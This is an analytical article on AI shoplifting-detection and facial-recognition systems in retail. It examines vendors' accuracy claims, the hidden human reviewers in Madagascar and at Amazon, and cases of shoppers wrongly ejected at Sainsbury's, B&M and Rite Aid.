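Midy, the sponsor of the French shop bill, told the law committee in January 2026 that theft-detection cameras reduce theft by 20% to 50%, but he gave no source. Before the debate he had met shopkeepers' representatives, French companies that make the software, CNIL and two ministries, and the figures may have come from one of those meetings. Without the underlying data, nobody can tell whether they describe typical shops or the vendors' best customers.

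According to Midy, theft can cost a shop up to 4% of its turnover, while the average profit margin is 2%. At that level of loss, cutting theft by 20% would save the shop 0.8% of turnover, and cutting it by 50% would save 2%, as much as the average margin. Savings of that size would matter a great deal to a small shop, which explains why shopkeepers might buy the software before anyone has tested it properly.

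Midy also said that the 2,000 to 3,000 French shops already using such software were very satisfied. Shops that found it useless have presumably cancelled, so the remaining customers would be mostly satisfied in any case. Users can also be satisfied when the benefit is limited. Midy's own report notes that staff involved in the Olympic trial were broadly satisfied, while the evaluation committee found the benefit real but limited, partly because so many police were present during the Games.

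Katiana Levavasseur, who supported the bill and spoke for the Rassemblement National, welcomed a temporary experiment because it would avoid permanent legislation for a technology that had not yet been proven effective. The committee made the scheme experimental until the end of 2031. Its safeguards included an evaluation committee and a register of alerts.

Official theft statistics won't help that evaluation much, because they include too few of the thefts to show whether an individual shop's losses fell by 20%. Levavasseur told the committee that the authorities recorded nearly 42,000 shoplifting offences in 2022, and her colleague Brigitte Liso gave 42,000 for 2024. Even if both figures are right and all the offences happened in the shops that Midy says have the software, that is about 14 to 21 a year per shop, while the example shop had 20 thefts a day.

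The register could be more useful, but only if staff record what they found. A list of alerts with times and camera numbers shows how often the software alerted staff. To calculate precision, the shop would also have to note whether the person had hidden an item and whether they paid for it. The results would also have to include the sensitivity setting, because a low rate of false alerts in shops using Veesion's mildest preset would not show how often false alerts occur at other settings.

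Midy's percentages allow a rough check on recall. If theft really fell by 50%, nothing else in the shop changed, and the whole fall came from staff responding to alerts, the software must have flagged at least half of the thefts that would have occurred, and more if staff sometimes arrived too late. The fall can't be used to estimate precision, because a system that flagged half the thieves and half the honest shoppers could produce the same fall.

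### Cameras at the checkout

Shops can count errors more easily when detection happens at the checkout, because staff can often check an alert within a minute. The attendant compares the contents of the bag with the receipt and finds either that an item is missing from the receipt or that the alert was wrong. Intermarché's test in the south of France used cameras in this way, and Tesco began using them at some of its self-checkouts in 2025.

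The intervention rate, the share of transactions in which the system stops a customer or calls an attendant, is easy to measure but ambiguous. A low rate may mean that the system seldom troubles honest people, or that it misses most unscanned goods. To find out which, the shop has to check some customers whom the system did not flag.

In an invented example, a shop has 1,000 self-checkout transactions in a day, and the system flags 30. Attendants find an unscanned item in 18 of those, so precision is 60%. They also check a random 200 of the other 970 baskets and find an unscanned item in 4. That suggests the system missed about 19 among the 970, for a recall of about 48%.

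The estimate is rough because the sample has only 4 misses, and the true recall could reasonably be anywhere from about 27% to 77%. A few weeks of checks would narrow the range. The checks would also inconvenience many honest customers, which is probably one reason to run them in a limited test and not every day.

Such a count still does not separate thieves from people who made a mistake. The shop recovers the price of the item either way, but describing every corrected transaction as a prevented theft could greatly overstate how many thefts the system prevents. If half of the 18 customers had missed a barcode by accident, the system prevented 9 thefts and corrected 9 mistakes.

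### Sainsbury's and the missing comparison

Sainsbury's, the British supermarket chain, uses watchlist matching from Facewatch. After trials at Sydenham and Bath Oldfield Park, it had the system in 55 stores by July 2026 and planned to add up to 150 more before Christmas, according to Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s ramps up facial recognition rollout to tackle shoplifting* (2026). Sainsbury's has claimed a 46% fall in theft and antisocial behaviour. It also says that 90% of the people the system identifies do not return, according to SC Media's *Sainsbury’s expands facial recognition use to combat shoplifting* (2026). The same article mentions a customer whom staff wrongly ejected.

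Poor recognition could increase the 90% figure, so it is not a measure of accuracy. Suppose 100 people are on the list and 40 of them come back. If the system recognises only 10 of the 40, and the shop relies on alerts to count returns, it will conclude that 90% stayed away. If the system recognised nobody, the figure would be 100%. To judge the system's effect, the shop would also need to know how many people stop coming after staff report them where there is no facial recognition, and whether those who stay away are stealing from other shops nearby.

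The 46% requires a comparison with similar stores that did not have the system. Analysts usually calculate the effect like this:

effect = 1 − (trial stores after ÷ trial stores before) / (control stores after ÷ control stores before)

The 46% fall could come from a very successful system or one that made little difference, depending on how incidents changed in the control stores. If they stayed level there, the effect would be the full 46%. If they fell by 20%, the effect would be 1 − 0.54/0.80, or about 33%. If they fell by 40%, it would be only 10%.

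The Foodstuffs figures are another reason to be cautious about the 46% reduction, which is surprisingly large for a watchlist alone. Across the company's New Zealand stores, repeat offenders committed 47% of recorded incidents. If Sainsbury's had a similar share, a watchlist would have to prevent nearly every repeat incident to reduce the total by 46%. However, British shops may have more repeat offenders, and the cameras may also deter people who are not on any list.

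### Why a fall in theft does not show that alerts are accurate

Retailers often run trials in the shops with the most theft, and this choice alone can produce a fall in thefts. Suppose a chain has 100 identical shops that each average 20 thefts a month. By chance, the two worst shops in a given month will have about 31 each. If the chain installs cameras in those two, thefts there should fall to about 20 each the next month, a drop of roughly 35%, even if the cameras have no effect. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Real shops differ in ways that last, so the effect is usually smaller, and comparing longer periods reduces it further.

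Crime totals also change for reasons unrelated to a trial. When Foodstuffs announced its early results, it reported that retail crime had fallen by 8% in a quarter across all its stores, more than 90% of which had no facial recognition. RNZ (2024) reported that the company's general counsel could not say what had happened in the 25 trial stores. In the following quarter, crime across all its stores rose by nearly 5%. Changes in how crime is recorded can affect totals even more. When the British Retail Consortium revised its survey questions, its national estimate of theft fell by almost three-quarters.

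Shops usually make other changes when they introduce new software. Foodstuffs puts large signs at the entrances of stores that use facial recognition, and it trains the staff who handle alerts. The signs can deter thieves, who don't know how accurate the system is. A shop may reasonably pay for that deterrence, but it might get much of the same benefit from signs, cameras and an extra guard. The Foodstuffs trial compared stores with and without facial recognition, so it doesn't show how facial recognition compares with spending the same money on staff.

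Even random alerts could reduce theft. Suppose a vendor sells the example shop a program that flags 115 of its 2,000 daily visits at random. On average, only about one of those visits involves a theft, so precision is about 1%. But staff now walk into the aisles 115 times a day, look around and offer to help someone. If this discourages a quarter of the thieves, theft will fall by 25%, and the shop may well recommend the program to other shops.

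Accurate alerts can also fail to reduce theft if staff are too busy or too frightened to act on them. They may even increase recorded theft at first, because the shop notices thefts it used to miss. Sales and customer complaints aren't conclusive evidence of accuracy either. Scarlatti found no detectable change in sales at the trial stores, but a person whom staff wrongly suspect may keep shopping there because there is no other supermarket nearby.

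A trial could separate deterrence from the effect of the alerts by randomly dividing similar stores into three groups. The first would carry on as before. The second would put up the signs and run the software, but save the alerts without sending them to staff. The third would use the complete system. Comparing the first two groups would measure deterrence, and comparing the last two would measure what the alerts add. Researchers could check the saved alerts against the footage and till records to find the software's precision, and watch randomly chosen hours of video to estimate how many thefts it missed.

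## The people who review footage behind automatic systems

The theft alerts that retailers receive depend on people as well as software, and some of those people work in other countries. They label the video used to train the software, and some also watch live video and decide whether to alert the shop. A cashier who gets an alert on their phone cannot tell whether the software or a person triggered it.

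### Watching shops from Madagascar

The most detailed account of this work is *The problem with annotation* (Le Ludec, Cornet and Casilli, 2023), which studies two French start-ups that sent work to Madagascar. All the company names in the paper are pseudonyms. One start-up makes an automatic till for canteens. The other, AIView, sells shoplifting detection that runs on a shop's existing cameras.

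In 2021 and early 2022 the researchers interviewed 26 data workers and eight start-up employees. They also spoke to the manager of a supermarket that used AIView. Probably only seven of the workers had worked on theft detection, but it could have been 21, because the paper mixes up the two start-ups' names when it gives the numbers. An unnamed French start-up gave the researchers access to its workforce and money to pay interviewees, but the findings are unflattering to the industry.

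AIView said on its website that its algorithm detected "gestures associated with theft" in real time and sent a clip to staff. The workers said they did much of this themselves. They received clips of six to eight seconds and had less than a minute to spot a theft. They labelled a clip "theft" if a customer put something in a personal bag, and "suspicious" if they couldn't tell whether a theft had taken place. Either label could send an alert to the shop. Their shifts covered nights and weekends, perhaps partly because AIView had customers in Australia.

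The footage reached Madagascar only a few seconds after it was recorded, so the researchers compared the workers to remote security guards. The researchers call this kind of work "AI impersonation" because people do a job that the customer believes software is doing. The same workers also did more ordinary data work, labelling stored clips in batches and checking each other's labels.

The researchers suspected that AIView's algorithm only detected human figures in the video. They inferred this from the workers' descriptions without examining the software, and the scale AIView claimed makes their inference doubtful. The company said it covered almost 5,000 cameras, which would produce 60,000 hours of video a day if each ran for 12 hours. AIView used four annotation companies, and the one in the study had about 100 employees. If all four were that size and worked only for AIView, each employee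 would have 150 hours of video to watch every day. Even if people appeared in only a tenth of it, each employee would still have 15 hours to watch. Either the software discarded more than empty scenes, or the workers watched only some of the cameras, or AIView exaggerated how many cameras it covered.

The supermarket still received many alerts despite the workers' checks. Its manager reported one every minute from the first floor and one every thirty seconds from the ground floor. At that rate, it would receive 180 an hour, or 1,800 in a ten-hour day, compared with 115 in the earlier example shop. If the supermarket had 5,000 visits a day and 1% of them involved theft, there would be 50 thefts. Unless some thefts produced several alerts, at least 97% of the alerts would be for something else. However, the manager may have been describing the busiest hours.

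Some of these alerts were operational false positives that came from the instructions, so even perfect reviewers would have sent them. One worker said that if a child broke a bottle, the label was "suspicious" and the supermarket got an alert. The supermarket also asked AIView to stop sending alerts about shopping bags because there were too many.

The workers helped improve the instructions by taking difficult cases to their team leaders, who could raise them with AIView. Managers at the contractor recalled that workers had noticed shoppers hiding products in their clothes and had no label for it, so the start-up created one. The lack of a label was a serious gap, because hiding goods in clothing is one of the most common ways to steal.

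In *Who makes the images legible?*, Le Ludec and colleagues (2025) returned to AIView and compared it with a system for public spaces. They concluded that automatic surveillance always relies on human mediators, including both the data workers and the operators who interpret the alerts. A comparison of two systems can't show that this is always true, but if operators count as mediators, it is true almost by definition for any system that sends its alerts to a person.

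A company can also employ people to label training clips without having them judge live video. In the Pulitzer Center's *Workplace Surveillance* (2025), the journalist Clément Pouré says he met people in Madagascar who had annotated video for Veesion's theft detection, but he does not say that they worked on live footage. Veesion (2023) described its product to CNIL as a decision aid that relied solely on algorithmic analysis of gestures and attitudes. Veesion used "solely" to rule out facial recognition and the tracking of customers, so the statement doesn't establish how much human work went into the product.

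### What the reviewers earn

The paper on AIView estimates salaries of $50 for a basic data worker and $200 for a manager, and hourly pay of $0.41 to $1.70. The hourly pay does not match the salaries, whether those are weekly or monthly. A larger and more useful survey by the same research project included interviews with 147 workers, managers and directors at ten Malagasy companies and a questionnaire for 296 data workers. According to The Conversation's *How low-paid workers in Madagascar power French tech's AI ambitions*, most of the data workers earned between 96 and 126 euros a month, while team supervisors earned eight to ten times as much.

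That is roughly 55 to 73 cents an hour for a 40-hour week. A worker who judged one clip a minute would earn about one cent per clip. The contractor adds its own costs and profit, but a vendor can still have a person check an alert for far less than the £1 of shop staff time assumed earlier.

Three-quarters of the workers had at least some higher education, and most spoke fluent French. Those in the formal economy generally had permanent jobs, but unions were weak and many workers did not know their rights. When the formal companies were short of staff, small informal subcontractors took on some of their work. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report from the German development agency GIZ, describes similar conditions in data work across South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, with informal employment and hard-to-trace supply chains.

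Poorly paid work is not necessarily bad. The canteen start-up had rejected anonymous online pieceworkers because it wanted people who would build up expertise, and both start-ups trained their workers and answered their questions. But the canteen start-up's chief executive called annotation "a low-value task", and it made up only 1% to 5% of project costs, so the companies had little financial reason to make it more efficient.

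### Amazon's Just Walk Out shops

Just Walk Out is Amazon's system for shops without tills. Customers identify themselves or tap a card when they enter, pick up what they want and leave, and the system uses cameras and other sensors to work out what to charge. In 2023 the news site The Information reported that people in India did some of this work. The site later reported in *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature* that, as of mid-2022, Amazon had more than 1,000 people there whose jobs included labelling video to train the system and double-checking some transactions. Amazon disputed the number but acknowledged both kinds of work.

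An anonymous source who had worked on the technology said it needed as many as 700 human reviews per 1,000 transactions, as Scientific American recounted. Amazon's target was 20 to 50, according to *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*. Many articles took the 700 figure to mean that people reviewed 70% of sales. That may be right, but the share would be lower if complicated shopping trips needed several reviews each.

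The story became less accurate as it spread. McGraw Hill's *Amazon Abandons Just Walk Out Cashier System* (2024) described the reviewers as more than 1,000 cashiers who rang up many of the transactions remotely. In a statement quoted in *Amazon denies 'Just Walk Out' tech relies on humans watching on CCTV*, Amazon denied that the technology "relies on human reviewers watching from afar". The company told Scientific American that "far fewer" people annotated shopping data than the press had reported, but would not give a number.

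Amazon's denial and the original report are mostly compatible. The Information reported that people labelled video and checked transactions, while Amazon denied that people watched shoppers live. The dispute is over the number of reviewers and reviews, which nobody outside Amazon can settle without the company's records.

Amazon removed Just Walk Out from most of its Fresh supermarkets in 2024 and switched to trolleys that show customers a running total. On 27 January 2026 it announced that it would close all its Go and Fresh shops, according to Fox 5 NY's *Amazon to close physical 'Go' and 'Fresh' grocery stores* (2026). The company said the shops had not achieved the customer experience or finances needed for a large expansion. Storyboard18's *Amazon to shut Go and Fresh stores* reported that Amazon will continue to invest in Just Walk Out and increasingly sell it to other businesses, such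 as food stands in stadiums. The figure of 700 reviews predates a new model that Amazon introduced in 2024, so it is a poor guide to how much human work the system needs now.

### Reviewing a bill and reviewing a suspect

Checking a theft alert is much harder than checking a Just Walk Out transaction, even though the reviewers may watch similar video.

The billing reviewer works out which items left the shop and with whom. The reviewer can often tell from the video, and has time to check because the customer gets the receipt by email after leaving. If the reviewer charges her for a sandwich she put back, she can see the mistake and ask for a refund. The theft reviewer has to decide within a minute whether a movement suggests theft. The customer doesn't know that someone is reviewing her movements, so she can't correct a mistake until a guard approaches her.

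The theft reviewer also has to be more certain than the reviewer who decides what to charge, despite having less time and a harder question to answer. In the earlier cost example, the threshold for accusing a customer of theft was about 95%. The same formula puts the threshold for charging her £5 at 50%, if wrongly charging her does about as much harm as failing to charge her.

When the canteen till in the Madagascar study cannot identify a dish with confidence, it offers the customer three choices and she picks the right one. This is an excellent check because she knows best what is on her tray. A theft detector has no equivalent, because asking a shopper whether she is stealing amounts to accusing her.

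### Selling human verification openly

Some vendors now advertise their human reviewers. Panoptyc's *Human-Verified Theft Alerts* says that its reviewers confirm each event before the shop receives an alert, and that this gives the alerts "a 99% accuracy rate". Anaveo, which equips shops and local authorities, promises far fewer false positives because both AI and an operator confirm each alert. A retailer that buys such a service at least knows that people are involved and can ask about them. Panoptyc's page does not mention who its reviewers are, how long they work or how much time they have for each clip.

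The page doesn't define "accuracy" either, but the word probably means the precision of the alerts that reach the shop. To reach 99% precision in the earlier example shop, a reviewer who passed 90% of the true alerts could pass only about one of the nearly 700 false alerts each week. That seems unachievable for clips of people putting things in their bags. It is more plausible for missed scans and suspicious refunds, which Panoptyc also covers, because a reviewer may be able to compare the video with a till record.

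Panoptyc's other figures suggest a very different service from AIView's. It claims 400,000 reviewed incidents and 25,000 shops, an average total of 16 incidents per shop. The supermarket manager in the Madagascar study would have received that many alerts in just over five minutes. Panoptyc suggests that managers use its clips to coach staff, deter theft, document incidents or escalate them. Most of this can wait until the shopper has left, so its reviewers may have much more time than AIView's did.

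### What a remote reviewer can know

In a clear six-second clip, a remote reviewer can see a hand go into a pocket and may be able to tell whether it is holding a phone or a bar of chocolate. The clip may not show where the object came from, and it ends too early to show whether the shopper paid. The reviewer also can't walk over and check the shelf for a gap.

A shop employee may know things that cameras don't record, such as that the man filling a bag in the storeroom is the owner's brother, or that the shopper with the open rucksack comes in every morning and always pays. The supermarket that complained about shopping bags knew that its customers carried goods in them. A remote worker who covers many shops would have to learn these things separately for each one.

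Remote reviewers have advantages too. They have no customers waiting, no reason to fear that the suspect will hit them, and no grudges against particular customers. They also see far more clips than a cashier does, which may help them recognise ambiguous movements.

A shop employee who checks an alert by replaying the remote reviewer's clip is likely to make the same mistake as the reviewer, as in the earlier calculation with two reviewers. A second check adds more if the employee looks at the shopper or the till record, which provides new evidence. But an alert labelled "verified" gives a busy employee a reason to skip this step, and the shop may then have only one human check when it believes it has two.

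### The employee who has to walk over

At a self-checkout, the last person to handle a theft alert is usually an attendant. Walmart, the American supermarket chain, began using checkout detection from the Irish company Everseen in 2017. By 2019 it was using technology from Everseen and others to watch self-checkouts and cashiers' tills in more than 1,000 stores, according to Scott's *Walmart Monitors Store Registers with AI-Powered Cameras* (2019). Each alert sends an attendant to help the customer, as HuffPost's *Self-Checkout Headaches May Be Putting Walmart Workers Too Close To Shoppers* (2020) explained.

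In January 2020 a group of Walmart employees wrote to the magazine WIRED that they were "past their breaking point" with the company's anti-shoplifting AI. The resulting article, *Walmart employees are out to show its anti-shoplifting AI doesn't work* (2020), reported their claims that the system mistook innocent behaviour for theft and often failed to stop real thefts. They said the false alerts annoyed customers and staff and made queues longer. An extract in Slashdot's *Walmart employees complain its anti-shoplifting AI is buggy, inaccurate and dangerous* quotes one worker calling it "a noisy tech, a fake AI that just pretends to safeguard".

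The pandemic made each false alert riskier, because an attendant had to approach a customer when both were supposed to keep their distance. A Walmart manager expressed strong concern about this extra contact in an internal message from April 2020. Walmart spokesman Scott Pope dismissed the employees' complaints as a non-issue and defended Everseen's performance, according to Fox Business' *Walmart says employee complaints about AI technology are a non-issue*.

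The anonymous employees worked at the company's head office, so they were not the attendants who dealt with the alerts. Their account is good evidence that the system caused enough trouble to worry people inside the company, but it does not show how often the alerts were wrong. Pope's defence is too general to establish that most were right.

More recent accounts from shop workers are hard to find. Pouré circulated an online questionnaire to French workers about surveillance technology at work and contacted several dozen unions, but received barely 30 responses. He blames the broad scope of his questions, but also says employees often don't know which technologies are monitoring them. French employers normally have to present new technology to employee representatives, so some unions may hold unpublished documents about theft detection.

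### Where the fatigue goes

Panoptyc promises shops "less alert fatigue", and a remote check can deliver this because a reviewer elsewhere opens the false alerts instead of shop staff. That may be a real improvement, since the reviewer has no customers to serve. But a reviewer who spends a minute on each clip judges 480 in an eight-hour shift, and the retailer cannot directly see how carefully they judge the last hundred clips.

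A retailer would notice if a tired reviewer started to approve every alert, because false alerts would reach the shop and staff would complain. If the reviewer instead started to reject almost every alert, the shop would receive fewer alerts and most of them would be correct, so the manager might think the service had improved until a stock count showed that goods were missing.

AIView's customers could confirm thefts and report false alerts, but they could hardly report a theft that neither the workers nor the shop's staff had noticed. When a worker in Madagascar made a mistake, an AIView employee held a video call, showed the worker clips of thefts and asked for the correct label for each. These calls can correct a misunderstanding about the labels, but they are unlikely to help a worker who knows the labels and missed a theft at the end of a night shift.

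## Cases in which shoppers were wrongly stopped

Some wrongly accused customers have gone to newspapers, campaigners or regulators. Their cases mostly involve watchlist matching, perhaps partly because shops put up signs about facial recognition, while a shopper stopped after a concealment alert may never learn that software was involved.

A watchlist can lead shops to accuse innocent people in three ways. A shop can report someone who did nothing wrong, the software can mistake an innocent shopper for someone on the list, or staff can receive a correct alert but approach the wrong person. A check that prevents one of these errors may not prevent the others.

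### A correct alert and the wrong customer

Warren Rajah was shopping at Sainsbury's in Elephant and Castle, south London, when three employees approached him. One looked back and forth between her phone and his face, then nodded to her colleagues, according to SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), a blog post. They took his shopping and told him to leave. The Independent's *Sainsbury’s shopper felt like a ‘criminal’ after facial recognition error* reported that the person on the watchlist was in the store at the same time. Facewatch, which supplies the system, later confirmed that Rajah was not on its database and had not triggered an alert.

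IBTimes UK's *Supermarket Chain Suspends Live Facial Recognition Scanners* dates the incident to September, while The Independent gives 27 January 2026. January is almost certainly right, because the trial began in September 2025 in only two stores, in Sydenham and Bath, and reached five more London stores later (IBTimes UK, *Sainsbury's Facing Scrutiny Over 200-Store Facial Recognition Expansion After Misidentification Chaos*).

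The employee checked before she acted, with a picture in her hand and Rajah in front of her, but she still got it wrong. Her task was harder than confirming a match, because staff who receive a correct alert have to find the right person among everyone in the shop without the software's help. They also know the person they want is probably nearby, so they may settle for the first customer who looks similar enough.

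### What happened in East Dulwich

On 6 August 2026 Matt Arnold, a comedy promoter, was at the Sainsbury's in East Dulwich buying drinks and snacks for a show at the football club next door. He had scanned his shopping at a self-checkout, used his Nectar loyalty card and was waiting for someone to approve the alcohol when two managers told him they could not serve him because of an incident earlier that week. According to Asian Trader's *Sainsbury’s pauses Facewatch system in East Dulwich store after customer wrongly challenged*, he said an employee told him the AI had identified him. He refused to let the managers escort him and walked out by himself.

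Facewatch told Asian Trader that it had sent the shop a correct alert and that the shop had mishandled it. If so, the alert must have been about someone else. But as Arnold left, he saw his own face on an overhead monitor with a red circle around it. This suggests that the software had matched him, though the monitor may have marked every face in view, or a manager may have picked his out by hand. The stored alert would show whether the software had matched him, but neither company described it in its public statement.

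Sainsbury's confirmed in IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's Facial Recognition Failure* that alerts can stay on staff devices for up to an hour. In the earlier example shop, which had about 200 ten-minute visits an hour, the person who triggered an hour-long alert would have left 50 minutes before it disappeared. If one innocent shopper in 50 looked enough like the picture to pass a quick check, about four such people would come in during the hour. An employee who looked at the alert late would then have several plausible suspects, all innocent.

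Sainsbury's says a trained manager reviews every match, but it does not explain in its statements what the two managers compared before they spoke to Arnold. He argued that a shoplifter would not fill a trolley, scan everything and use a loyalty card. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Buckle and Farrington found that shoplifters often buy something too, and paying on one visit does not prove that a person stole nothing on an earlier one. Arnold's behaviour was still a good reason to recheck the match, and the managers had time because he was waiting at a till for staff. They could have compared him with the picture again and checked when the person in the alert had come in.

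Arnold asked them to leave his shopping in the trolley. About five minutes later a friend came in, paid for all of it and took it to the show. Arnold said the staff did not seem to wonder why a shoplifter would arrange this. Head office apologised the next day and sent him £150 in vouchers, which he gave to a food bank.

Sainsbury's suspended the system in that store for more training, and live alerts had resumed by October, according to TechRadar's *Sainsbury’s 'dangerous' facial recognition is back, months after ejecting an innocent shopper*. On 7 November, staff at the Bromley branch told Monia Indge, a 58-year-old former teacher with terminal cancer, to leave. Head Topics' *Sainsbury's Facial Recognition Error Bans Terminal Cancer Patient for Life* gives two incompatible explanations, that the software matched her wrongly and that it correctly flagged a shoplifter who came in at the same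 time. Facewatch says the alert was correct, and Sainsbury's again blamed human error. If both companies are right, Sainsbury's staff made the same kind of mistake at least three times in ten months, and the training after the earlier incidents did not prevent the last one.

### Innocent people on the watchlist

A reviewer who correctly matches a shopper's face to a watchlist photo can still help accuse an innocent person if the shop should never have put that person on the list.

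In February 2026 an employee of the discount chain Home Bargains told Ian Clayton, a 67-year-old retired health and safety specialist from Chester, to put everything down and leave. She said Facewatch had identified him as a shoplifter. He made a subject access request, a formal request for the personal data a company holds about someone, and learned that someone had wrongly connected him with a theft during an earlier visit.

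Jennie Sanders, 48, was in a Birmingham branch of another discount chain, B&M, when a guard said the system had flagged her and he would have to follow her around the shop. Știrile ProTV, a Romanian broadcaster retelling a Guardian investigation, reported that she was on Facewatch's list for allegedly stealing a bottle of wine. She says this never happened. B&M told her it no longer had any evidence, including the video from that day. Facewatch removed her from its list.

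Clayton's entry was wrong. Nobody can now prove whether Sanders took the wine, but because the shop deleted its evidence, it has little justification for continuing to treat her as a thief.

Staff at B&M's Cardiff Bay store barred Byron Long in April 2025, accusing him of stealing £75 of goods on an earlier visit, but the company still had video of that visit, which confirmed that he had paid for a £7 packet of cat treats, according to SmarterArticles. B&M offered him a £25 voucher, which he refused.

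The same blog post describes how people got on the list in 2022, based on a legal complaint that the campaign group Big Brother Watch made that year. Shop staff could upload a photograph and a short description of someone they reasonably suspected, including for incidents from the previous two years. They did not need a police report, and nobody told the person. Other subscribing shops then received the entry if they were within 8 miles in London, or within up to 46 miles in very rural areas.

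One mistaken report could cause trouble in many shops, and better facial recognition would make the problem worse. If the software recognises a wrongly listed person on half of her visits, staff will approach her half the time, but if the vendor improves recognition to 99%, they will approach her on nearly every visit. The only effective check is for someone to confirm that the original video shows a theft before adding her to the watchlist.

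### False matches at Rite Aid

The best-documented case of false matches comes from the United States. In December 2023 the FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, sued the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its use of facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. The company settled, so the details below are allegations that were never tested at trial.

Rite Aid's list contained tens of thousands of people. Employees added many blurry pictures from security cameras and their own phones, and the company told store security to "push for as many enrollments as possible", according to the FTC's longer account. Most entries carried the instruction "Approach and Identify". Staff who received a match were supposed to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused. Staff therefore had their instructions before anyone in the shop had confirmed the match.

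The system produced thousands of false matches. In one five-day period, a single picture triggered more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores, from New York to Seattle. Staff in the Bronx uploaded another picture in May 2020, and it triggered over 1,000 alerts in the following months, 99% of them around Los Angeles. These were nearly 5% of all alerts in that period, so the system must have sent a little over 20,000 in total.

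An employee in Los Angeles had no easy way to see this. A single alert looked plausible, and only someone who examined all the alerts for that picture would have noticed that the same person could not be in so many places. Rite Aid could have spotted the problem by counting false matches. Its second system let employees report a "bad match", and company policy required them to do so, but the FTC says Rite Aid did not make sure they did. It also kept no accurate record of what happened after alerts.

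Rite Aid's training covered how to use the website and add people to the list, but the materials mentioned false matches only briefly, if at all. *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition*, a summary by the law firm Manatt, describes two serious results. An employee stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. In another store, the system matched a Black woman to a picture that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". They called the police and asked her to leave before they realised the mistake. A glance at the two faces should have prevented this, so the most likely explanation is that nobody compared them until after the call.

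The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years. Under the terms the FTC announced, Rite Aid would also have to tell people in writing if it later added them to any such system or took action against them because of it. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* followed in February 2024.

### Unequal errors by race

The FTC alleged that Rite Aid's system was more likely to produce false matches at stores in neighbourhoods where Black or Asian people were the largest group than in those where white people were. Because this comparison is between neighbourhoods, it does not give error rates for Black, Asian or white shoppers. Poorer pictures or more alerts in some stores could explain part of the difference. But the agency also concluded that Black, Asian, Latino and female customers were at greater risk of a false match.

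The British Home Office has also acknowledged that facial recognition cameras are more likely to misidentify Black and Asian people than white people, and women more than men, according to Retail Gazette's *Shoppers wrongly accused of theft by facial recognition systems* (2026). In a police case, Wilding and Booth reported in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that officers held Alvi Choudhury for almost ten hours over a burglary in a city he had never visited. The software had confused him with another man of south Asian heritage.

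In the earlier watchlist example, where one visitor in 1,000 was on the list, a false match rate of 0.1% made about half the alerts false. If the rate is 0.2% for Black visitors, and the same share of them are on the list, two-thirds of the alerts about them are false. A reviewer who rejects 90% of false matches in both groups will still approve twice as many false alerts per thousand visits by Black shoppers as per thousand visits by others. To remove the inequality, the reviewer would have to reject a larger share of the false matches of Black people. A reviewer who finds those faces harder to tell apart will increase the inequality.

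None of this proves that race played a part in the Sainsbury's cases. If the companies' account is correct, the software did not match Rajah to anyone. The question would then be whether staff confuse some groups of customers more often than others, which no one can learn by testing the software alone.

### What 99.98% accuracy could mean

Facewatch and Sainsbury's respond to these cases by saying that the system is 99.98% accurate. According to IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's AI Facial Recognition Flags Innocent Shopper as Shoplifter*, the figure covers two matching algorithms and a human verification stage, but not what happens after the alert reaches the shop worker's device. Rajah's removal therefore does not lower the figure. An alert about Sanders would count as accurate, because she was the woman on the list.

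It is less clear what the remaining 0.02% is a share of, so the number of false matches among Facewatch's alerts could be tiny or very large. Facewatch sent 297,433 alerts between January and June 2026, about 1,643 a day. The middle two rows of the table depend on the number of faces checked, so they use an invented network of 1,000 shops with 2,000 visits a day each, or 362 million visits in six months.

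| What the 0.02% might mean | False matches sent to shops in six months |
|---|---|
| Share of alerts that are false | About 59 |
| Share of innocent visitors whom the system wrongly flags | About 72,000, or 24% of alerts |
| Share of all decisions that are wrong, including misses | Anywhere from 0 to about 72,000 |
| Share of possible matches that checks remove before an alert goes out | 0, if the checks catch every false match |

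Most people probably understand the figure as a share of alerts. If they are right, precision is 99.98%, and the network sends a false match about once every three days. That precision would be extraordinary, although two algorithms and a trained reviewer could remove many errors.

Arnold understood the 0.02% error rate as a share of shoppers. He said that even a small error rate is "a lot of people" when millions visit Sainsbury's every week. Asian Trader quotes him as using 0.2%, which is ten times too high, but his reasoning would be correct if the rate were a share of visitors. At 0.02%, a million innocent visitors would produce 200 false matches.

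An accuracy figure for all decisions would say very little, because software that never raised an alert could score just as highly.

Facewatch's explanation is closest to the last row. It told IBTimes UK that the 0.02% was a tolerance band that additional checks filter out before alerts reach staff, not a real misidentification rate. If the denominator is possible matches, the checks removed only about 59 of them in six months, or one in 5,000. With so few false matches to catch, reviewers would be especially prone to automation bias. Facewatch could clarify the figure by publishing how many possible matches its reviewers see, how many they reject, and how many of the rest later prove wrong. SmarterArticles points out that the company itself decides which matches were correct and that the figure is not an independently audited error rate.

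Facewatch's chief executive, Nick Fisher, described the cases that the Guardian reported as three errors among more than 500,000 alerts a year. That would be an error rate of 0.0006%, but it counts only the mistakes that the newspaper found.

### Whether the software and the staff can be judged separately

Facewatch and Sainsbury's say the software was right and the staff made a mistake. Fraser Sampson, a former British surveillance camera commissioner who is now a non-executive director of Facewatch, defends this distinction in *Is tech blaming making facial recognition a victim of its own success?* He compares the technology to a roadside breath test, which gives an indication and leaves the decision to a police officer. He argues that wrong results are very rare and that the error is "invariably" human. He also worries that organisations could avoid responsibility for their own decisions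 by blaming the technology.

That worry is reasonable, because a manager who ejects the wrong man should not be able to blame the computer. But the breath test has two safeguards that the shops lack. Its result belongs to the driver who blew into the device, so the officer doesn't have to search a crowd for the right person. And as Sampson explains, a positive result leads to a second, evidential test, whereas staff made Rajah and Arnold leave without one.

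Critics reply that the alert, the employee's response and the decision to remove someone are parts of one process, as IBTimes UK argued after the Arnold case. Arnold said that people "just listen to what the machine tells them to do". Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, considers mistakes inevitable when a national retailer carries out so many identity checks.

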